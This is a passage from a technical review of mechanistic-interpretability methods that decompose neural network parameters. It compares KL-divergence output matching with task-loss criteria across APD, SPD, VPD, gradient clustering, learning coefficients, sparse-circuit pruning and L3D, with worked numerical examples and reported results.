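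Differences of this size are large enough to affect which subcomponents VPD keeps. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the two sparsity penalties added about 0.22 to the loss at the end of the main run, with an average of 205 active subcomponents per position, or about 0.0011 for each use of a subcomponent. If a subcomponent only raises a probability from 0.997 to 0.999 at some position, deleting it there adds at most 0.0007 to the loss, so deletion usually reduces the total loss. (The frequency penalty is smaller for rarely used subcomponents, so VPD might keep one of those.) At a position where the model is evenly split, the same contribution makes a difference of 0.12 nats, and VPD would keep the subcomponent.

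A subcomponent's importance under KL divergence depends partly on how sure the model already is. The subcomponent can receive the same input and add the same amount to the same logit at two positions, yet count as used only at the one where the model is less sure. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's predictions, since probabilities of 0.997 and 0.999 are nearly the same prediction. It is less helpful for finding everything that supports an answer, or how much damage to the model would change the answer. Squared error on the logits would count the subcomponent's contribution even where the model is already sure.

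However, KL divergence doesn't allow a decomposition to drop all of the subcomponents that support a token. Suppose seven subcomponents each add 1 to the first token's logit, together raising its probability from about 0.48 to 0.999. Removing one raises the divergence to 0.0007 nats, removing two to 0.0044, three to 0.016, and all seven to 0.73. The sparsity penalty falls only in proportion to the number removed, so training should drop a few and keep the rest. If the seven contributions are equal, comparing outputs doesn't determine which ones are dropped. A reader of the finished decomposition could easily mistake the remaining subcomponents for the whole mechanism.

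Squared error on probabilities, the last row of the table, falls off even faster. It also gives a poor training signal when the ablated network is confidently wrong. If the target model is evenly split between two tokens and the ablated network assigns 0.999 to the first, the slope with respect to that token's logit is 0.499 for the KL divergence and 0.002 for the squared error. Gradient descent on the squared error would therefore barely correct such a large mistake.

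### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence isn't symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, with the target model first, averages over tokens that the target model considers likely. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the ablated network first, averages over tokens that the ablated network considers likely. Suppose the target model's probabilities are $(0.495, 0.495, 0.01)$:

| Ablated network | Effect of the ablation | Target first | Ablated first |
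|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | loses a likely token | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | promotes an unlikely token | 0.64 | 1.61 |

KL divergence with the target model first heavily penalizes the ablated network for assigning very low probability to tokens that the target model gives substantial probability, while the reverse order heavily penalizes it for assigning substantial probability to tokens that the target model gives almost none. The order matters much less for small changes, because both versions have the same quadratic approximation. In the two-token example at 0.5, reversing the order changes the result from 0.120 to 0.111.

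The order matters more for VPD's adversarial search, which tries to maximize the divergence. If an ablation pushes the second token's probability towards zero and moves it all to the first, the target-first divergence grows without limit, while the ablated-first divergence levels off at about 0.69 nats. A search using the ablated-first version would therefore gain little by further suppressing a token to which the target model gave a high probability.

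Bushnaq and colleagues put the target model first when comparing outputs in the VPD paper, and Braun and colleagues do the same in APD's general distance. The SPD paper puts the ablated network first, which would be the reverse direction if read literally as a KL divergence. But the order is probably only notation, since the VPD paper restates the same loss with the target model first, and the order makes no difference to squared error.

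PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* takes the prediction as its first argument and the reference as its second, but weights the log-ratios by the reference. Passing the ablated output first and the target output second therefore computes KL(target ‖ ablated). SPD's formula lists the outputs in the same order as these arguments, so it doesn't establish which direction the released code uses.

### Training on one measure or the other

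None of the three papers trains the same parameter decomposition with each of KL divergence, squared error on the logits and cross-entropy against the labels. The closest comparison is in the VPD paper, where Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, which replace a network's feed-forward layers with sparser approximations. They trained some to reproduce each layer's output under squared error, and others to preserve the final next-token probabilities under KL divergence.

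VPD achieved lower cross-entropy than the squared-error transcoders at comparable sparsity, but its lead disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders with KL divergence. This suggests that the training target substantially affected task performance, though the gain depended on running the transcoders as they had been trained. Transcoders trained on the original network's activations raised cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 nats when run on those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each received activations already altered by the transcoders before it. Transcoders trained on altered activations raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 nats when run on the original activations. The researchers conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors.

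The KL-trained transcoders were also less reproducible across random seeds. The average cosine similarity between best-matching units was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained with squared error and 0.44 for those trained with KL divergence. For transcoders that write to several layers, the averages were 0.61 with squared error and 0.35 with KL divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

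These problems shouldn't be attributed to KL divergence itself, because the two kinds of training differ in where they measure the error as well as how. Squared error applied layer by layer constrains every intermediate result, whereas KL divergence on the final output allows errors in one layer to compensate for errors in another. Squared error on the final logits would allow almost as much compensation. The sparse-autoencoder studies by Braun, Taylor and colleagues and by Karvonen have the same limitation, since they compare KL divergence on the output with reconstruction of activations.

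A smaller squared error inside the network doesn't guarantee a closer output. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares sparse autoencoder reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The autoencoder reconstructions changed the output more, as measured by KL divergence, which suggests that their errors are systematic. The post warns that reducing reconstruction error further may not make the autoencoders more faithful.

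For parameter decomposition, a controlled experiment would change $D$ and retune the sparsity penalty, while keeping the target model, the ablations and the place where outputs are compared fixed. The penalty needs retuning because squared error depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every output quadruples it, so a coefficient chosen for KL divergence in nats has no fixed meaning for squared error. Without retuning, one measure might seem to yield fewer mechanisms only because its penalty was stronger.

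### Grouping subcomponents by their effect on the output

SPD and VPD group subcomponents by coactivation, meaning how often they are important on the same inputs. Another approach is to group subcomponents that change the output in similar directions. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an unreviewed 2026 report by Mayner hosted by Goodfire, compares the two. For the second approach, it derives the similarity measure from the Fisher matrix, which is the curvature of KL divergence.

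Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the grouping rule. The main test used 20 published decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD. On a score where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, coactivation averaged 0.99 and Fisher similarity averaged −0.01, and coactivation scored higher on all 20. K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix that also accounts for each layer's inputs, averaged 0.25.

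Fisher similarity can fail when two separate mechanisms respond to different inputs but change the output in the same way. In constructed cases of this kind with unrelated triggers, coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher similarity. Fisher similarity did better on 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation carried no useful signal, scoring 0.36 against about zero. Mayner treats that result as a check on the instrument, not as evidence that Fisher similarity works whenever coactivation fails.

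In a follow-up on the language model that VPD had decomposed, Mayner kept progressively more groups switched on and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. A smaller area under the resulting curve meant a better grouping. Coactivation again did best. Fisher similarity, included only as a control, had an area 0.011 larger than coactivation's and also did worse than a control that ignored the direction of the output effects. The originally planned test was inconclusive because the text data didn't record which document each passage came from.

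These results are a reason not to group finished subcomponents by output direction alone, but they provide little evidence about which distance to use in training. Every decomposition was already complete, and the coactivation scores came from importances that SPD and VPD had learned by matching outputs. The toy networks also don't output probabilities. With the usual assumption of equal noise on every output, their Fisher matrix weights all outputs equally, as squared error does, so the main test didn't involve saturation.

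## What have methods based on the task loss found in parameter space?

APD, SPD and VPD split a network's weights into a sum of parts. Most methods based on the task loss do less than this. Some group the inputs on which a network seems to use the same weights, some measure how much a part of the network matters, and some cut the network down to what one task needs. Another method decomposes gradients without using labels but, like the methods based on the task loss, does not test whether the output is preserved.

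### Clustering the gradients of the loss

Almost two years before APD, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that larger models have a lower loss because they have learned more quanta. To find some quanta, they looked at the gradient of the task loss on individual tokens. If a model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, changing those weights should affect both losses, so the two gradients should point in similar directions.

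Their method computes one gradient per token over the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. It scales every gradient to length 1, measures the angle between each pair, and groups the tokens with spectral clustering, a standard technique based on pairwise similarity. This takes a lot of compute, so they applied it to the smallest model in the Pythia suite, which has 19 million weights outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, excluding those it could predict by copying an earlier sequence, and set the number of clusters to 400.

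Many of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason. A few were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence, where the correct number varied between examples. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of the comma after opening phrases such as "A few moments later".

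The cluster sizes are weaker evidence. The theory predicted that they would fall off as a power law with exponent −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On an artificial task with known subtasks, the same procedure gave about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4.

Braun and colleagues share the intuition that different gradients reflect different mechanisms, but object that clustering gradients doesn't decompose them. Suppose predicting a token uses two mechanisms whose gradients are equally long and at right angles. The token's gradient is their sum, at 45 degrees to each. Clustering has to group the token with one mechanism or the other, or start a third cluster for the combination. None of these options recovers the two original gradients.

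In language, predicting a token probably usually involves several quanta, since Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. Their clustering, however, assumes that each token depends on only one. They also describe the clusters as examples of skills, not explanations of how the model carries them out.

The labels affected these results only by helping to select the tokens. A loss below 0.1 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%, so the correct token was also the model's first choice. Replacing each label with the model's first choice would therefore leave all 10,000 gradients unchanged.

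The labels would matter a great deal when the model's prediction is uncertain. In the "sky" example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three logits is $(-0.5,0.4,0.1)$ if "blue" follows and $(0.5,-0.6,0.1)$ if "clear" follows, and the cosine between the two is −0.94. If the three logits depend on the weights equally strongly and in unrelated ways, the gradients in weight space are also nearly opposite, and the method would separate two copies of the same input with different labels. Sampling the labels from the model's own predictions would make the method output-based, but an uncertain prediction would need many samples to avoid the same problem.

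Later work has focused more on the theory of scaling than on the clustering. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model can accurately predict how the loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

### How flat is the loss around an attention head?

Clustering groups inputs but doesn't identify which weights they share. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead start with a known part of a network, such as one attention head, and measure how freely its weights can change before the loss changes.

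Their measure refines the learning coefficient from singular learning theory. Hold all the other weights fixed, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance does:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} .$$

If the loss rises quadratically along some direction, halving $t$ shrinks the permitted range by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient. A direction along which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. A head with 1,000 weights, in which the loss is quadratic along 40 directions and flat along the other 960, has a coefficient of 20. Roughly, a head with a higher coefficient takes more information to specify.

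The "weight" refinement restricts the measurement to one head. The "data" refinement computes the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training distribution. Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient with a random walk that stays close to the trained weights and favours low loss. The estimate is proportional to the average loss along the walk minus the loss at the starting point.

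They applied this throughout the training of two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers. The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged. When they clustered the resulting curves, the clusters matched the head types they had identified separately from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to carry out simple algorithms such as induction, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Heads with high coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent.

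Measuring the loss on code separated the heads further. The coefficients of the multigram heads in the second layer were lower on code, and those of the induction heads were higher. Two induction heads with almost the same coefficient on ordinary training text had clearly different ones on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that the one with the higher coefficient specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for that head did involve more punctuation and syntax.

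A third result concerns heads that cooperate. The researchers used a one-layer transformer as the source of the data, so the coefficient measured information about the simple multigrams that such a model can predict. Partway through training, this information began to decline in the first layer's multigram heads, although ablations showed that these heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. They seem to have begun supporting heads in the second layer. One second-layer head matches brackets, and replacing its input from the first-layer multigram heads damaged its predictions for nested brackets at about the time the coefficients changed. At the end of training, the same intervention had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

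The coefficient requires the weights to be at a local minimum of the loss. Wang and colleagues say they have no clear way to check this, and that the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum during training. They trust the order of the estimates more than their values. A minimum is also less likely when the loss is measured on code alone, because training minimised the loss on the whole mixture of text. If the loss slopes at the trained weights, the random walk drifts towards lower loss and the estimate falls, possibly below zero, for reasons unrelated to the head's complexity.

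An output-based version would avoid this, because the behavioral loss is at its minimum by construction on any data, including code. The experiment with the one-layer transformer already comes close to such a version, since the labels come from another model. If the labels were instead the two-layer model's own original predictions, the test would in effect be output matching.

The two versions might well agree for most heads on the training text, but a head that only moves probability between wrong tokens would have a higher coefficient under the behavioral loss. The head measurements don't include a comparison of the two versions.

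Neither version finds mechanisms by itself, because someone has to choose the head and the data. APD doesn't require those choices. Braun and colleagues speculate that some form of the weight-refined coefficient could replace rank as APD's measure of simplicity. Rank depends on how a network divides its computation into layers, so APD may treat a mechanism spread over several layers as more complicated than an equivalent one in a single layer.

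### Pruning a network to a target loss

Pruning uses the task loss to test what a network can do without. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI combined pruning with sparse training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

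They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two completions. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 nats:

1. Attach an on-off mask to every node, where a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the activations passed between layers.
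2. When a mask is off, freeze the node at its average activation over the training data. This is called mean ablation.
3. Train the masks to minimise the task's cross-entropy plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss.

The masks are the same for every prompt and position, so this gives one circuit per task, whereas SPD and VPD choose subcomponents separately for each input. The models have sparse weights, and Gao and colleagues would have preferred to prune individual weights, but they pruned nodes because that was computationally simpler.

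At any target loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

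A target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 0.86 for the correct answer. If the full model gives that answer 0.99, the circuit can leave out everything that raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.99. Because the target is an average over prompts, the circuit can also fail on some prompts that the full model gets right. For example, a circuit that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 95% of prompts and 0.06 on the rest also has a loss of about 0.15.

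The pruning can also remove parts of the network that only cause mistakes. Suppose the full model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.7, and pruning a harmful part raises it to 0.86. The circuit meets the target, but on a two-way choice its output has a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats from the full model's. If the full model instead starts at 0.99 and the circuit gives 0.86, the loss rises by 0.14 nats and the KL divergence is 0.11, so the two tests nearly agree. An output-based version of the pruning would only need to replace the cross-entropy in step 3 with the KL divergence from the unpruned model. On easy tasks, it would probably find similar circuits.

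Some mistakes survive pruning because they come from the same mechanism as the correct answers. One circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the whole context, and uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average, and found that the full model fails on long nested lists. The circuit had not been selected to reproduce this error, so the finding is good evidence that it describes the model, at least for this mechanism.

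They also simplified their account of bracket counting by hand, covering six channels but omitting a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. In a few cases, they removed nodes that looked redundant and rescaled others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They do not regard mean ablation as a perfect measure of faithfulness. Like APD's test, it tries only one combination of ablations, so it can miss a pair of components whose effects cancel.

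More generally, Braun and colleagues argue that a mask over neurons or individual weights can only find mechanisms that line up with those units, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee this alignment. Sparse training makes it more likely but requires training a new model. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability.

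To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Here they did match outputs, by running networks that mixed sparse and ordinary layers and penalising the KL divergence from the ordinary model's predictions. They then used the task-loss pruning to find a circuit in the sparse model, and chose a node in it that encodes the type of quotation mark. Changing that node and translating the change through the bridge made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other type of mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

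Follow-up work has moved from circuits for a task to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of one weight at a time in sparse models, with the ordinary language model Pythia-70m as a control. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. Interpreting ordinary models still requires finding the right directions in weight space.

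### Decomposing gradients towards a reference output

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) looks for such directions in ordinary networks. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, keep the per-input gradients of quanta discovery but break each one into a sum of parts, which clustering cannot do. Despite the name, L3D does not use the task loss. It uses the gradient of a divergence between the network's output on one input and a reference output $y_r$:

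$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big)\Big|_{W=W_0},$$

where $W_0$ is the trained weights.

Chrisman and colleagues chose the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as the reference. A direction in weight space then counts as relevant if moving along it brings the output on $x_i$ closer to or further from some other typical output. The reference cannot be the network's own output on $x_i$, because the divergence is then at its minimum and the gradient is zero. They also considered a uniform output, which ignores what the network normally produces, and the average output, which might be unlike any real output.

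If $D$ is KL divergence with the reference as its first argument, its gradient has the same form as that of the task loss, $J^\top(p-r)$, but $r$ is the prediction for an unrelated input instead of the label. When the network is already nearly certain of the correct label, $p-r$ is close to zero for the task loss but usually large for $D$. L3D can therefore detect the weights that produce an answer even when the network is nearly certain of it.

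An earlier method by Matena and Raffel, which Chrisman and colleagues cite, finds the main directions of the Fisher matrix for each input without needing a label or a reference.

L3D learns a fixed set of directions, called subnetworks, each made of low-rank matrices. One learned map converts every gradient into one number per subnetwork. L3D keeps the largest tenth of these numbers across a batch and sets the rest to zero, and a second map rebuilds the gradients from what is left. Training minimises the size of the error relative to the size of the original gradients. The toy networks used squared error as the divergence, and the larger models used KL divergence:

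| Network | Subnetworks | Relative error | What L3D found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% | One per feature, nearly parallel to the true directions |
| Linear combinations of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% | One per input |
| Squares of 5 inputs, four hidden layers | 5 | 32% | One per input |
| One attention block of an 8-million-weight story model | 100 | 40% | Mostly recognisable phrases and grammar |
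| One block of a small image classifier | 100 | 23% | Some animal faces, colours and backgrounds; about 40% unused |

In the second network, the coefficients read from the subnetworks correlated strongly with the true ones ($r^2=0.92$). Another toy network had 30 inputs that switched on and off in groups of five. L3D found one subnetwork for each of the six groups and left two subnetworks unused.

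The errors have at least two sources. In the first network, Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference between features that are active together. In the third network, keeping a tenth of the numbers allows an average of only half a subnetwork per input, so a large error was unavoidable.

In the language model, one subnetwork responded to "Thank" before "you", and another to phrases such as "shook his" before "head". Chrisman and colleagues judged most of the 100 subnetworks to be interpretable, but they didn't score them against a baseline, and they describe these runs as primarily qualitative. The subnetworks also failed to capture 40% of the gradient, measured by length.

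Each L3D subnetwork is a direction in parameter space with no defined magnitude, and the subnetworks don't have to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that L3D reconstructs gradients, whereas APD and SPD reconstruct the weights. In the toy networks, moving the weights along a subnetwork's direction mostly changed the outputs it was meant to affect. But there is no defined amount to remove, so one cannot test whether the output is preserved when the unused subnetworks are ablated. L3D assumes that the effects of small weight changes predict those of large ones, which Chrisman and colleagues list as a limitation. They also leave open whether a decomposition should include mechanisms that every output depends on.

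A task-loss version of L3D would use the correct label as the reference. The gradients would be largest where the network makes mistakes and almost zero where it is confidently right. Since L3D keeps the largest numbers in each batch, its subnetworks would mostly describe the weights behind the mistakes. Quanta discovery avoids this by scaling every gradient to the same length, and L3D could do the same. However, two inputs that use the same mechanism might still need different subnetworks if their labels differed.

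### Has anyone compared the two criteria directly?

No published study seems to have run the same decomposition method once with output matching and once with the task loss. Gao and colleagues use both criteria, but they train their bridges with KL divergence and select their circuits with the task loss. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extends SPD to transformers and uses KL divergence from the target model in all its reconstruction losses. The differences between the methods in this section and APD, SPD or VPD therefore can't be attributed to the criterion alone, because the methods also differ in what they decompose, what they ablate and whether they choose parts for each input or for a whole task.

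## What do the results on language models show?

VPD's training doesn't use cross-entropy against the real next token, so the cross-entropy scores that Bushnaq and colleagues report show how much of the original model's task performance is preserved by training to match its outputs.

The target model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were still alive at the end of VPD's training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At an average position, 205 subcomponents are in use, meaning that their importance is above zero, with only 19 of them in the second layer and 92 in the last. In the second layer's attention, the query matrix has just 15 live subcomponents,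 although its rank could be as high as 768.

### Cross-entropy with different masks

The cross-entropy depends heavily on what happens to the subcomponents that VPD considers unimportant. All of the masked runs below leave out the Delta-component:

| Masks | What remains in the network | Cross-entropy (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
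| All set to 1 | Every subcomponent in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | Important subcomponents, plus a random share of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Rounded at 0 | Only subcomponents with importance above 0, in full | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Rounded at 0.1 | Only those above 0.1, in full | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Rounded at 0.5 | Only those above 0.5, in full | 3.02 | 8.0% |

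The score of 2.72 shows only that the subcomponents add up closely enough to the original weights. Any other way of splitting the matrices into pieces with the same sum would get the same score, whether or not the pieces were mechanisms.

The rounded masks, which test whether the subcomponents that VPD selects are enough by themselves, raise the loss by 0.23 to 0.31 nats. Dropping every subcomponent with an importance between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 nats, so those subcomponents contribute very little to performance. Random masks do better than rounded ones, at least partly because on average they leave an unimportant subcomponent half on.

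Scores measured with rounded masks, or with the importances themselves as masks, are useful only because VPD doesn't train on those masks. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, including them in the training loss would make almost perfect scores trivial to achieve without capturing more of the target model's computation.

A cross-entropy of 2.71 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is about 0.067. This falls to 0.058 with random masks and to 0.049 with the harshest rounding. As with quantization, the changes at individual positions could be larger than the change in the average. The average loss would also rise by 0.13 nats if the loss rose by 0.63 at half of the positions and fell by 0.37 at the rest. The published result tables give no KL divergence for these masks, although it could be computed from the same forward passes.

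### Why does a small loss gap cost so much compute?

Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of the target model's training compute that had been used when the model first reached the decomposed network's validation loss. Every training step here used the same amount of compute, so 26.9% corresponds to about step 26,900 of 100,000.

This score drops so much because most of the fall in training loss came early. A network that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats, and the target model presumably started near there. Its loss was down to 3.02 by step 8,000 and 2.84 by step 26,900, and the remaining 73,100 steps lowered it by only 0.13. Random masks undo that last 0.13 nats, which is about 1.6% of the total improvement in loss but took 73% of the training compute.

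The percentage is useful because late improvements take a lot of compute and may reflect subtler abilities. However, two networks with the same loss can make very different predictions, so the ablated network may not behave like the target model at step 26,900. The percentage may also be somewhat too high, because the learning rate fell gradually over the full run. A shorter run with its own complete schedule would probably reach 2.84 before step 26,900.

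Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other reported value to compare with theirs. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder that has 16 million latents (learned features) recovered 10% of the compute. Their range of 8% to 27% comes from decomposing nearly all of a language model, which is harder than replacing one layer. However, the autoencoder uses only its active latents, so it is fairer to compare it with the rounded masks, which recovered 8% to 12%. They also warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

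### How bad is the worst permitted ablation?

The scores above come from random masks or fixed rules. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the adversarial search on 128 texts of 512 tokens and measured the KL divergence from the target model:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a network that ignored its input and gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the ablated network's divergence is far higher, because it gives almost no probability to tokens to which the target model gives high probability. After 20 steps, it can still produce text that makes some sense.

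If VPD's importances were strictly correct, no number of steps would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suggest improving the search used in training, although they don't think complete robustness is desirable. Cross-entropy under random masks doesn't reveal this problem, since the same decomposition scores a respectable 2.84.

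Training VPD without the adversarial loss, but with otherwise identical settings, gave a much higher cross-entropy when the numbers $r$ that set the masks were small. When $r$ is near 0, the masks delete almost everything that VPD classes as unimportant. Random sampling practically never tests this case, since with 100 unimportant subcomponents, the chance that every $r$ falls below 0.1 is $10^{-100}$. An optimiser can push all of them towards zero at once. Both runs used KL divergence from the target model, so a different choice of ablations can improve task performance even if the reference stays the same.

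### Does VPD beat transcoders?

VPD had a better trade-off between sparsity and cross-entropy than transcoders trained on squared error on all three measures of sparsity that Bushnaq and colleagues used: active units per module, active units needed to reconstruct a layer's output, and total active parameters. They used several measures because one active subcomponent is not equivalent to one active transcoder latent.

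VPD lost that lead against transcoders trained on KL divergence. Single-layer transcoders with 16 active latents per layer, trained and tested on the original activations, raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.23 nats, while VPD raised it by 0.42.

But those transcoders did well only when run the way they were trained. Even the most robust kind, trained one layer at a time, raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 nats when used singly and by 0.56–0.99 nats when used together. By contrast, VPD raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 nats whether each layer received original activations, received activations altered by earlier replacements, or was the only layer replaced.

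Bushnaq and colleagues see VPD's higher loss in the matched tests as an expected result of faithfulness, because transcoders can learn to correct for each other's errors. The results fit this explanation, but VPD also trains on a wide range of partial ablations, some of which resemble the test conditions, so its stability is partly a result of that training.

Other tests evaluate the units themselves. In one, a language model sees five text examples and has to find the one that doesn't activate a given unit. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the transcoders trained layer by layer when importances below 0.1 were ignored, and transcoders trained on KL divergence did worse. Matching the final output evidently isn't enough by itself to produce units with a clear meaning.

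VPD also preserved internal activations better than one might expect from a method that only compares final outputs. Its mean squared error on hidden activations was 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a run trained directly on this error.

The number of subcomponents that VPD uses seems stable. When the number available ranged from half to four times that of the main run, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive. This count is lower than the earlier 10,000 because it includes only subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used almost all their available latents, and larger ones often split one latent into several. Of the live latents in a single-layer transcoder with a dictionary of about 4,000, 57% had more than one match in a dictionary of 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

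The individual subcomponents are less stable. Across random seeds, the average cosine similarity between best-matching rank-one subcomponents was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

### Pruning for a single prediction

Even a short prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents. To study one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and train a new, smaller set of importances for that prompt. They start from the importances that VPD predicted and keep the penalty on using too many subcomponents, but change the comparison of outputs. For a chosen token $y$ at position $t^*$, the loss is

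$$-\ln p_{\text{masked}}(y\mid x,t^*).$$

Unlike VPD's training loss, this loss measures one token at one position and doesn't use the target model's probabilities. It keeps falling if the masked network becomes more confident in $y$ than the target model was. The criterion now has the form of a task-loss test that penalises only worse predictions.

The new set still has some connection to output matching, because it can include only subcomponents that VPD had already marked as important on the prompt, and because Bushnaq and colleagues choose tokens that the target model predicts well. They also describe a version that uses KL divergence from the target model at position $t^*$, but their case studies use cross-entropy.

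In one case study, the prompt is "The princess lost her crown" and the chosen token is "her". The target model gives it a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned once with random and adversarial masks, which left 150 subcomponents, and once with the importances as the only masks, which left six. We can calculate the loss on "her" from the probabilities they report, along with a lower bound on the KL divergence. The bound treats all tokens other than "her" as a single outcome, which can only make the divergence smaller:

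| Subcomponents kept | Masks in the test | Probability of "her" | Loss (nats) | KL divergence, at least (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | None | 0.586 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 150 | Random | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 150 | Adversarial | 0.443 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 6 | Importances | 0.895 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 6 | Random | 0.969 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 6 | Adversarial | below 0.0005 | above 7.6 | 3.8 |

The two criteria clearly disagree in the second row. The loss on "her" falls almost to zero, but the KL divergence is at least 2.2 nats because the tokens that shared the other 41% of the probability have almost none left. The adversarial masks with 150 subcomponents give "her" the probability closest to the target model's.

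Bushnaq and colleagues reject the six-subcomponent version as an account of the computation because it collapses under adversarial masks. They also take it as evidence of unfaithfulness that sets pruned without adversarial masks often predict the token much better than the target model does. However, the 150-subcomponent version also does this under random masks, and under importance masks its probability for "her" reaches 1.000. Adversarial training cannot prevent this, because the adversary only searches for masks that make "her" less likely, not for masks that make it too likely or redistribute probability among the other tokens. Using the KL version at the same position would penalise both.

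The difference between six and 150 somewhat overstates the effect of adversarial masks, because the importance penalty was also stronger for the small set, with a coefficient of 1.0 compared with 0.09 for the large one. In a second case study, where the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", the coefficients were much closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, but pruning still left 14 subcomponents without adversarial masks and 158 with them. The stronger penalty therefore can't be the main reason for that second difference.

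The bracket example also shows how a check on the correct token can miss a step of the computation. Deleting the relevant output subcomponents of the second attention layer from the target model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the same deletion in the pruned set, the probability stayed near 1 with the importances as masks but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks. Someone who saw only the result with importances as masks would conclude that the layer didn't matter.

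The small sets are still informative. For the princess prompt, all six subcomponents belong to two pathways that are also prominent in the larger set. One carries information about "princess" forward through the last attention layer, and the other responds to the verb "lost". Deleting the first pathway's main output subcomponent from the target model changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". This result supports the claim that the pathway carries gender, and it doesn't depend on the pruning loss.

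### Editing one subcomponent

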